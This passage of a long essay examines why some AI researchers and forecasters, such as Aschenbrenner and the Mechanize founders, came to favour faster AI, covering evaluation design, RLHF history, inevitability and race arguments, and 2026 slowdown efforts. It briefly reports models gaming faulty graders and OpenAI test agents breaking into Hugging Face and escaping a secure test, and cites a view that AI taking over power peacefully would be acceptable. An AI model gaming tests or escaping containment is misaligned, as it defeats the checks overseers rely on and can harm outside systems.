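Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in the same spring. Both had watched its models improve while working there and expected AGI soon, but Kokotajlo went on to warn the public about it, while Aschenbrenner went on to invest in it. Working near the most advanced AI evidently does not affect everyone the same way, but it could still help explain why some people come to want faster AI.

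Working close to fast-advancing AI could draw researchers in through their beliefs, their skills or their social ties. People who watch models improve month after month may start to feel that AGI is real and worth having. Those who measure AI for a living learn many of the skills its builders need. And people whose colleagues and friends build AI may find it hard to keep thinking of the work as harmful. Of the five acceleration advocates, only Aschenbrenner had worked at a leading AI company before he became an advocate. The four from Epoch studied AI from outside, although OpenAI had paid them for FrontierMath, so skills probably matter most for them.

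### Does seeing progress create conviction?

People in the industry expect AGI sooner than outsiders. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) contrasted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with the economist William Nordhaus. Amodei thought AI might surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything within two or three years, while Nordhaus thought that could be more than a century away. But people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to apply to a company that is trying to build it, so the gap does not show that working there changed their minds.

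Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research at the big labs, Ngo (2026) recalls a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike argued to DeepMind's safety team that AGI was about six years away. By Ngo's account, Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was almost the only other person there who was sympathetic. DeepMind's senior scientists had firm ideas about which algorithms mattered, and the few who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that it would have to learn by acting in a real or simulated world, so they paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Daily contact with research had made them confident in their own approach and slower to notice that another one was working.

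People who believe that AGI is near can also disagree about whether to welcome it. One commenter under Ngo's essay thinks that many safety researchers are worried about AI but, deep down, more excited by it than repelled. The commenter traces this to the transhumanists who shaped LessWrong and hoped that superintelligence would cure death. On this account, such people react to a new AI ability first with delight and only later with dread. The commenter admits to having no specific examples, but the description fits Barnett and Erdil, who talk mostly about AI's potential benefits. Hinton saw the same progress but left Google to warn about it.

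### How an evaluation becomes a training product

There is more evidence about skill, because Mechanize has described its methods publicly. The Game Boy Advance test it released in May 2026 shows each step.

An engineer first chooses a task. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion among Mechanize staff, Niederman, Yang and Erdil recommend a task that models can almost do. Erdil says asking GPT-5.5 to pick up a microphone would be a bad choice, because it would score zero and nobody would learn anything. Mechanize chose to have an agent write an emulator, which lets a console's games run on another machine.

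The engineer then builds a place to do the work. In this case, the agent gets a finished emulator that behaves correctly. It can load a game, press any sequence of buttons and see what should happen, much as a programmer might with a real console on the desk.

The next part, the grader, takes the most care. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu explain in *Introducing GBA Eval* (2026) that the console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same buttons pressed at the same moments always produce the same pictures. They recorded button presses that play through parts of several games. The grader feeds these to the agent's emulator and to Mesen2, a very accurate open-source emulator, and compares every frame. Other tests check the sound and finer hardware behaviour. Epoch AI notes that gameplay counts most towards the overall score. No person has to judge the result, so a lab can run the test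 as often as it likes.

Finally, somebody uses the grade. Researchers may use it to decide which training method to keep, or they may train the model on it directly. One common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = grade of this attempt − average grade of the group

The usual version also divides by the spread of the grades. Suppose four attempts at the emulator score 20, 30, 40 and 70 out of 100. The average is 40, so their advantages are −20, −10, 0 and +30. Training then makes the choices in the best attempt more likely and those in the two worst less likely. If all four attempts had scored zero, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Training tasks, like evaluations, therefore have to be at the edge of a model's ability.

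Because benchmarks and RL environments have the same parts, Yang and colleagues treat them as "essentially interchangeable". They also describe the emulator test as analogous to Mechanize's confidential work for the top labs. Benchmarks and environments differ mainly in quantity and price. A lab needs a huge variety of training tasks and may use each one only a couple of times. It runs a trusted evaluation on hundreds of versions of a model that the public never sees, so it will pay more for each test. Someone who has spent years making a few very good evaluations has practised the kind of work that sells for more.

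Good graders are also hard to write. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that nearly 60% of a subset of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests that would reject correct solutions. Faulty tests make evaluation scores misleading, and when used in training they also change the model. Erdil told his colleagues that models trained on such tasks learn to guess what a hidden test will check and neglect everything else. Safety researchers also spend much of their time looking for ways a model can earn a high grade without doing what its makers wanted. A researcher who learned to spot such cheating because they feared deceptive AI would be immediately useful to a company like Mechanize.

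### A list of gaps is a list of things to build

To forecast AGI, a researcher has to ask what AI still cannot do. Each gap is a reason for a forecaster to expect a delay, but a lab can also pay a supplier to help close it. In his conversation with Barnett in early 2025, Erdil pointed to AI's slow progress in acting independently, using common sense and doing routine tasks, according to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. When Mechanize launched a few months later, its founders listed weak agency among the faults that their environments would help to correct.

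The emulator test added an entry to the list. The agents' programs usually started a game well but went wrong once somebody played it. Yang told Niederman and Erdil that most models tested their work by letting a game start without pressing any buttons. The better ones, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got past the start menu, but none played the games. An observer can learn from this that coding agents test their work poorly, and an engineer can also learn what to reward next.

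Erdil attributed this weakness to the difficulty of testing for it. Real users do things that no programmer expects, such as pasting a whole document into a password box, and nobody has found a cheap way to put realistic users into a test. Labs struggle to train a skill they can't measure. If that is right, anyone who finds a way to measure a missing ability also makes it easier to create, even if they only wanted to know how close AGI was. The problem extends to safety tests. A commenter under Ngo's essay who had worked on *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, reported that scores on about half of the benchmarks it examined rose in step with a model's general ability.

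Epoch, a nonprofit that informs the public, now lists the emulator test among the benchmarks it tracks, so it is using the same test as Mechanize, a company that supplies the labs. Still, the Mechanize founders' skills explain what they were able to sell better than why they wanted to sell it. Sevilla knows about the same gaps but has not started such a company. METR's staff also write tests of long tasks, and METR uses them to judge how dangerous models are.

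### Ngo's levers

Ngo thinks the desire to do something important influences people more strongly than having usable skills. He writes that many people in AI safety "really want to pull some lever that feels important", and that they favour arguments that justify pulling it. His suggested reasons include a need to have an impact, fear of wasting one's potential, and the money, prestige and closeness to power that tend to come with big levers. People who study what could make AI dangerous are well placed to find those levers because they have to work out what drives AI progress.

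Ngo supports this with a history of the past decade, beginning with learning from human feedback. Around 2018, three researchers had plans for supervising AI systems that might become more capable than their supervisors. Paul Christiano proposed building a strong system out of many copies that each imitate a person. Geoffrey Irving wanted AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, and Leike wanted to use AI to help people assess the work of other AI. They went on to build a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kidd gave as an example of safety work that also made models more useful. The researchers applied it first to simple behaviour in toy worlds and then to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person trying to make AI more capable would have done very little of this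 engineering differently.

The feedback research also gave people a reason to want stronger models. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the scale-up from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which used 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Part of his argument was that safety researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it inside the company.

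By 2021 John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, was working on WebGPT, which let a model look things up online. Ngo remembers him arguing that it was an alignment project, roughly because a model with access to sources would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time later replied that the honesty argument had been obviously weak, and remembered saying so to everyone involved. One person from the WebGPT team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since it kept the question-and-answer format and human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

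Something similar happened at DeepMind. Irving moved there from OpenAI. He warned his new colleagues that a race had begun without their noticing, according to a passage Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which its makers presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but that it proved necessary for "a real chatbot". Ngo considers Sparrow important for Gemini, Google's later family of models. He also thinks Anthropic's first paper followed the same pattern, because its researchers built a general assistant so that they would have something to align.

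Ngo took part in the events he describes, and his account relies on his memory and on private conversations. He openly declines to take his former colleagues' stated motives at face value. He has withdrawn one claim, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale, after commenters gave evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months. His list of who built what is easier to check than his explanations of why they did it, and most of his critics argue about the explanations.

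Ngo objects that people who promised to advance safety faster than capability did the opposite, and that their colleagues were too polite to point it out. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. The researchers in his history sped up AI while saying that they wanted to make it safe, whereas the founders of Mechanize said from the first day that they wanted to speed it up.

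### Christiano's defence and other replies

By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and left for the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what it does, so researchers had to get a basic version working before they could try anything harder. He did not defend every use of the method, and he warned against a "vague association" between progress on human feedback and progress on alignment.

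He also thought that human feedback added little to the commercial value of AI, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. ChatGPT would have had much the same effect, he wrote, if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations. One critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling, guessing that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of research investment, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. A participant in the same discussion pointed out in reply that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and predicted that Schulman would have found this method or an equally good one without help from safety researchers.

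Ngo tried to settle the point with OpenAI's own finding that people rating its models preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, objected that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please those same raters, which would exaggerate its lead. Ngo accepted that correcting for this could greatly shrink the effect. He still distrusts Christiano's defence because its original version did not mention ChatGPT. That omission is a fair reason to read the defence with care, but it doesn't show how much later a product like ChatGPT would have arrived without the feedback research, and neither man has a good way to measure that.

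Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI at tasks that people cannot easily check, gave the most detailed reply. He wrote that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices did harm, he ought to change his own work. But he thought that Ngo had counted the harms and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Marks argued that today's models could do great damage but mostly don't, and that they often reason in plain language that people can monitor. He also expects any real progress on alignment to make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. If he is right, the fact that alignment research helped to sell AI does not mean the research was a mistake.

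Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of that to luck. Marks has the stronger argument, because Ngo's history covers what the research sped up much more fully than what it prevented. But Marks also said that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially valuable. That supports Ngo's claim that the two kinds of research have become almost indistinguishable at the labs.

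Another commenter objected that the lever argument didn't explain why Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small group doing alignment theory. Ngo answered that the benefits of working at an AGI company diminish after the first few years. That may be true, but if his explanation fits both staying and leaving, those careers are not evidence for it. He conceded more on a different point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics, had praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on human feedback, in which researchers trained models to summarise text and measured how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said that praise from such a critic moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

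### Colleagues and bosses

The best evidence on this question is what Ngo admits about himself. Prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While he was there, he heard Sam Altman, its chief executive, argue that faster progress would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo describes "flinching away" from doubting this. He stopped believing it only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which seemed to him to contradict the argument. He also reread an old post about the field's reluctance to challenge AGI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he feared that such talk would alienate OpenAI.

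These admissions are unflattering, which makes them more believable, and there is a record of the vote. They show that working at OpenAI made him less willing to criticise it, but not that it made him want AI sooner.

Some of the pressure to keep quiet was official. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company advised researchers to dismiss existential risk as science-fiction alarmism when asked about it. Loosening this policy took months of internal argument. The commenter says the resistance came from middle managers who did not think AGI was plausible soon, rather than from senior leadership.

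Jan Kulveit, the alignment researcher who had asked the founders of Mechanize about gradual disempowerment, described how such pressure might change beliefs. In his view, people rarely decide to help cause a disaster for money. Their beliefs shift until the work that brings money or status seems harmless or even helpful, and clever people produce cleverer justifications. His own research group in Prague got almost no credit for withholding several ideas for making language models more capable. The ideas, which it discussed at a retreat in early 2023, included giving the models room to write out their thinking. Another commenter applied the argument to Ngo, suggesting that his attacks on the field had won him more respect than his job at OpenAI did.

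None of the founders of Mechanize has said that working close to fast-advancing AI changed their views. Their investors included a researcher at Anthropic, but people also choose friends and backers who already agree with them. While the founders worked at Epoch, its donors' worries about AI gave them a reason to be cautious.

### Insiders who became more worried

People who joined a lab with different opinions should have left with similar ones if working close to fast-advancing AI set the direction of their views, but should have moved further apart if it mainly strengthened their existing leanings.

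Working at OpenAI evidently did not stop some safety researchers from criticizing it. Kokotajlo was thinking about how AI might go wrong before he joined the company in 2022, and he left two years later because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, while OpenAI denies that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

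Irving helped build language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, then left for the British government's AI Security Institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Irving explained that safety work at the labs makes AI safer and also speeds it up. He thought the arguments for doing this work were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He had accepted the reasoning for years, but being close to the results made him less comfortable with it.

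Leike did not move as far. He lost faith in OpenAI but did not conclude that safety researchers should stay away from the most advanced models, and he went to Anthropic, another leading lab. Ngo believes Leike has played a significant part in a push there to automate alignment research. Ngo expects that push to speed up AI research in general, because an AI that is good at alignment research will also be good at other AI research.

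All these people were working on safety or governance when they became critics, and Kokotajlo at least was already worried when he joined OpenAI, which supports the idea that closeness strengthens an existing leaning. But famous cases are a biased sample here too. Kulveit pointed out that people listen to Kokotajlo largely because he used to work at OpenAI, and that a more cautious version of him who had never joined would struggle to get noticed. People who joined a lab and gradually came to share its view are also hard to spot, because they have no reason to announce it. Ngo thinks that he and Kokotajlo learned to resist pressure by facing it directly, while most alignment researchers at OpenAI became worse at resisting it. He adds that nobody at Anthropic has publicly resigned over its decision to compete at the frontier. Its staff may have gradually accepted that decision, or they may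 simply think it was right. Marks, for one, says that Anthropic's leaders have generally responded well to good arguments about safety.

Having a product ready also doesn't always make people want to release it. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of starting a race. Ngo, who doesn't admire the company's strategy, gives it credit for that decision.

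Working close to AI therefore seems to have affected members of the group differently. It gave the founders of Mechanize a line of business and customers, but Besiroglu seems to have been enthusiastic already, and Barnett's moral argument owes little to contact with the labs. Aschenbrenner is the most likely to have really changed direction. Ngo, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, remembers him as very active in arguing for safety, yet within months of leaving, Aschenbrenner was writing mainly about beating China. His priorities may have changed while he was at the company, but his quarrel with OpenAI over foreign spies would explain the new emphasis at least as well as the appeal of the technology would.

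## Did they conclude that AGI was coming anyway?

Someone who thinks AGI will arrive whatever they do has less reason to stay away from building it. Aschenbrenner and the founders of Mechanize all treat its arrival as more or less settled. The founders say that technology follows a course nobody can change, while Aschenbrenner says that China will not hold back even if America does. Others in the industry, including Sam Altman, have argued that progress now prevents a more dangerous jump later.

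### A fixed course

Six months after launching their company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. They compared humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. Critics often ask why the three don't build tools that help people work, rather than agents that replace workers. The three called this a false choice, arguing that agents will be far more useful and that somebody will build them.

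The founders' main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his a month later. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the same patent office on 14 February 1876. The founders add that chips powerful enough to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

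The founders also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. The founders conclude that most problems have only one efficient solution.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The example shows that a society can leave a useful invention unused for centuries. It applies less well to AI, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts to compete against, whereas AI companies watch each other closely.

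The near-ties between inventors are good evidence that inventions seldom depend on one person. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case is little evidence of what happens when governments or companies try to hold a technology back. Similarly, the date for GPT-4 is only the earliest time anyone could have trained such a model. If OpenAI had never existed, the chips might have gone to other uses for years.

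People disagree about how many years individual decisions brought AGI forward. In a passage quoted in *What just happened?*, the journalist Karen Hao argues that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money, could have started the race to build enormous models. Ngo disagrees, arguing that computing kept getting cheaper and somebody else would eventually have tried. Drago thinks that a few decisions, such as Google's choice to publish the research behind today's language models, brought AGI decades closer. Ngo's view seems the most plausible. Cheaper chips made large models likely in the end, but particular people had a lot of influence over when they appeared.

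### If America holds back

Aschenbrenner argued more narrowly in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military and economic advantage. He thought China could still catch up by building power stations and chip factories faster than America and by stealing American research. He had little hope for a treaty, because either side could break it and win within months. Officials have since made similar arguments. A US Treasury official said America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

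Aschenbrenner thinks AGI is coming but regards the winner as undecided, which is why he wants America to try harder. He also wants a large lead partly for safety. With a two-year lead, a country could spend several months checking its systems without falling behind, which it couldn't do with a two-month lead.

Amodei started from the same premise when he called for slower development in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. If America is 12 months ahead, for example, it can slow down by at most 12 months. If American labs instead sped up by six months and Chinese labs matched them by copying their methods, America would still be 12 months ahead, but everyone would have six months less to prepare.

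The race argument therefore supports widening America's lead much more strongly than it supports speeding up the whole field. Protecting the labs from spies, which Aschenbrenner had urged OpenAI to do, would help America without bringing AGI closer. The argument also relies on a forecast of what China will do, and Chinese officials may be making the same forecast about America.

### Progress now to prevent a jump later

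An overhang is an unused stock of some input to AI, such as chips or untried ideas, that could allow a sudden jump in ability once somebody uses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already discussing the possibility in 2008. According to Ngo, people later used it to argue that AI development should go faster, because if labs use up the easy improvements now, later progress will be slower and therefore safer. Ngo heard this argument from Altman at OpenAI.

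Paul Christiano has made the most careful case for it. He argued that when few people work on language-model agents, easy improvements pile up like "dry tinder", and progress becomes abrupt once investment arrives. Similarly, he argued that if a training run for transformative AI already costs $10 billion, it is harder to multiply the budget suddenly than if it costs $1 billion. He also thought that holding back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then react in a rush.

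He would be right if the world's stock of AI chips kept growing quickly during a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that labs stop training larger models for three years while the stock doubles every year. When training resumes, a lab could use eight times as much computing power as before in a single step. Without the pause, it would have reached that level in three smaller steps, and researchers could have studied the models in between. The pause would have gained very little. But AI companies pay for most of those chips. If the stock grew by only 20% a year once they stopped buying, it would be about 1.7 times as large after three years, and the pause would have gained meaningful time.

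Current investment in AI makes the second case look more realistic. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also objects that research builds on earlier research, so doing some sooner usually lets people do more later. And he complains that safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up almost every input, including algorithms, spending, public awareness and visas for researchers, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. He notes that Aschenbrenner's fund has invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in making chips.

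Ngo's last objection is that many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI systems could improve AI very quickly without more hardware. If so, using up spare chips never offered much protection, and work justified as reducing the overhang brought that rapid improvement closer. Ngo does not expect this to happen, but he points out that people who do can no longer rely on the old argument.

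Christiano's reasoning still applies when people hold back one input while the others keep growing, but it cannot justify speeding up all of them at once. Carl Shulman, of Aschenbrenner's fund, has made a related case against pausing early. He thinks the public and the companies will tolerate only so much pausing, and that a pause will do more good when AI is more advanced. Someone who accepts this argument should be preparing for a later pause.

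### What a certain endpoint leaves open

Even if the founders are right that full automation is coming, that does not settle when it will come, how safe the first systems will be or who will control them. The founders accept that the timing is open, since they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others. A commenter on LessWrong compared the situation to a car travelling at 60 miles an hour, which will stop whether the driver brakes gently or hits a wall, though how it stops matters to the passengers.

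Some determinists are alarmed for this reason. *Water Above the Ocean* is an essay by a writer who shares much of the founders' view of technology but fears the result. The writer argues that once governments no longer need their citizens' work, people will have to depend on the kindness of rulers or on what little power they still have.

Barnett is less troubled by this because he has unusual views about who should inherit the future. In a May 2025 comment on KatjaGrace's post *Winning the power to lose* (2025), he wrote that, as far as he cares about distant generations, he does not particularly favour humans over AI systems. Someone with this view loses less if humans end up without control, and can more easily treat the endpoint as all that matters. Most people would probably want to know much more about that endpoint.

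The founders' argument also invites a reply that anyone in a competitive industry can make: if we don't do this, somebody else will. The usual word for this is replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if a given person or firm did not. An invented example shows how much it excuses. Suppose that AGI is 60 months away and that a firm supplies 2% of whatever input is limiting progress, such as good training tasks. If the firm closed, rivals would supply 80% of what it had been making. Its net effect is:

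2% × (1 − 80%) = 0.4%

0.4% × 60 months = 0.24 months, or about a week

Without rivals, the firm would have brought AGI forward by about five weeks. Competition cuts that by four-fifths, to about one week, and reduces any harm or good the firm does by the same proportion. If faster AI is harmful, the firm is responsible for much less harm than it seems to be, but replaceability can't turn that harmful work into good work. If AI would cure diseases, patients get their cures one week earlier because of the firm, rather than five.

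The founders could reply that getting AGI a week sooner is worthwhile, because more than a million people die each week at the current rate, and in the most hopeful case AI would save them all. That is a fair answer, but having a week less to make AI safe must also count. The argument then depends on whether faster AI is good, and no longer on whether AGI is inevitable. A firm's earnings, however, do not shrink at all, because its customers pay for the full 2%, including the part that rivals would have supplied.

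The excuse also fails when everybody uses it. If fifty firms like this one supply the whole input, each can say it speeds up progress by only 0.4%. Those effects add up to 20%, but if all fifty firms stopped, there would be no input left. Ngo suspects something like this happened with ChatGPT. He expects its makers thought another lab would release a similar product if they did not, but the most likely rivals also employed researchers who worried about AI and were telling themselves the same thing.

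This reasoning does not apply to a firm that does the work more safely than its replacement would. Safety-minded labs often say they do. Mechanize's founders do not claim this in their essay, and the claim would be hard to support because the company's customers decide how to use what it sells.

### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

The founders expected readers to object that people have controlled technologies before, and they discussed several cases.

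| Technology | What happened | The founders' explanation | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Regulation nearly ended it in the United States | Coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job at a similar cost | AI that assists workers might also be a good enough substitute for AI that replaces them |
| Nuclear weapons | Many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread | Nothing else is nearly as powerful | Stockpiles are far below their Cold War peak, and no country has used one in war since 1945 |
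| Human cloning | Nobody has developed it, about a generation after it became feasible | Its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear | A generation is a long delay |
| Printing | Catholic monarchs censored it, but Protestantism still grew | Control failed | The censors wanted to control what people printed, not to do without presses |
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports, and smugglers took the designs abroad | Control failed | The ban may still have gained Britain time |
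| Strong encryption | The US government tried to restrict it in the 1990s | The effort collapsed within five years | Software is easy to copy, but training the largest models takes huge data centres |

Drago objects that the founders begin by claiming that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, but end by claiming this only of technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. He thinks this makes the theory impossible to refute, because the founders can say that any technology people gave up must have had advantages that were too small or too slow.

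That criticism is too harsh, because the founders give a test that can be applied in advance. AI clearly passes it, since a country that automated most of its work would soon be much richer and stronger than one that did not. Nuclear weapons pass it too, and several countries have them. No example on either side is a clear case of the whole world permanently giving up something that would have made its owner much more powerful within a few years.

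But most people who want slower AI are asking for a delay, and history gives more reason to think that is possible. The founders themselves write that delay or regulation "may be possible". Cloning has already been delayed for a generation. A critic of the essay replied that a similar delay for superintelligence might be very useful, because people could learn how to build it properly. Even a five-year delay, about as long as the American fight over encryption, would double the time left in the 60-month example.

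People can also steer technology by building a better alternative. For decades renewable energy cost more than fossil fuels, and governments and investors paid to develop it until it could compete. Drago thinks they could do the same for AI that helps workers, but warns that they would have to start soon, while ordinary people still earn enough to be valuable customers. *Prophets of Inevitability*, an older MIT Technology Review essay, gives the example of household refrigerators, which run on electricity instead of gas largely because the power industry influenced buyers decades ago. But both kinds of refrigerator kept food cold, whereas the founders would say that an AI that needs a human beside it is not a close substitute for one that works alone. They are probably right about cost.

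### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Early in 2026, Amodei still called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By June, Quartz reported that his company, Anthropic, wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told CNN that he felt he was in a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei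 and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, in a passage quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had endorsed slower development, though not a halt. Altman said progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown, and both said each company should set its own pace.

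Axios's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma explains why the labs want an agreement. In the dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition and the prospect of selling shares discourage it. This is a different problem from the one in the founders' essay. If incentives are driving the race, an enforceable agreement could change them.

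Such an agreement may be illegal, however. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would leave subscribers with worse products for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

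David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that they only wanted rules that suited them. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training again later in September, after its agents escaped another secure test. But by 19 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described capabilities as advancing "scary fast".

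Two months is too short to judge the promises, since the labs had probably begun work on those models before making them. So far, OpenAI has shown that one company can pause some of its training, but nobody has shown that the leading companies can slow down together. Mechanize's founders allow for delay, so these events do not refute their view. But several people with the most control over the pace of AI now describe that pace as something they can choose, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a stream that nobody steers.

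### Reason or excuse?

The determinism essay appeared after its authors had founded a company to automate all work, so critics suspect that they needed an excuse. One critic on LessWrong guessed that people who stake their careers, money and status on a project will unconsciously resist seeing that they have a choice. Drago suspects a more practical motive. He argues that AI companies are desperately short of talented people, and that Mechanize can recruit them more easily if they think the outcome is certain. The essay does end by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

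Drago also thinks that people who really believed in inevitability would not need to do anything about it, but someone can be sure that a cure is coming and still work to bring it sooner, which is what the founders say they are doing. The last part of their essay argues that full automation is desirable because of the wealth and medical progress it would bring. Another critic took the shortness of that part, compared with the rest, as a sign that the founders were trying to justify something they knew was wrong. But Barnett has defended the benefits of faster AI at length elsewhere, so the length of one passage is poor evidence of that.

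About two years before the essay, Barnett described a future in which AI gradually takes over the economy and people then lose control. He called this somewhat likely and "very bad", and he thought people might use AI to foresee and avoid it. The critic on LessWrong compared this with the essay and concluded that Barnett had forgotten his own arguments against inevitability. Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than the comparison suggested. He said he had worded the old comment badly and had always objected mainly to AI systems seizing power by force. He now thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people handed over power peacefully and legally. Another participant, who disagreed with the charge of rationalisation, thought the founders had held similar views well before they started Mechanize.

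Barnett's reply explains why he no longer sounds alarmed, but not where the determinism came from. When he wrote against an indefinite pause in 2023, he must have thought that people were capable of one. Barnett, at least, seems to have opposed delay first and adopted the language of inevitability later, after he had a company to defend. This fits the critics' suspicion about the essay, but it also suggests that fatalism probably did not lead him to Mechanize. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, also explained the founders' decision without appealing to fatalism.

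The explanation doesn't fit the other two any better. Sevilla argues from the benefits of AI to people alive now. Aschenbrenner fears foreign rivals, and seems to have done so before he started his fund, but he assumes that the result depends on what Americans do. Barnett, too, still writes as though AI could be delayed. In January 2026, three months after the essay, he was arguing against those who want to delay it, and he objects to governments blocking it, which suggests he thinks they could.

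## What could funders and training programmes do differently?

Funders decide whom to pay, what to ask them beforehand and who owns the results. The five explanations suggest different changes to these decisions, and fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, asking job applicants whether they fear AI might keep out people who would go on to found companies like Mechanize, but it could also make a forecasting group's work less trustworthy. Some people think funders don't need to change anything.

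### The case for changing nothing

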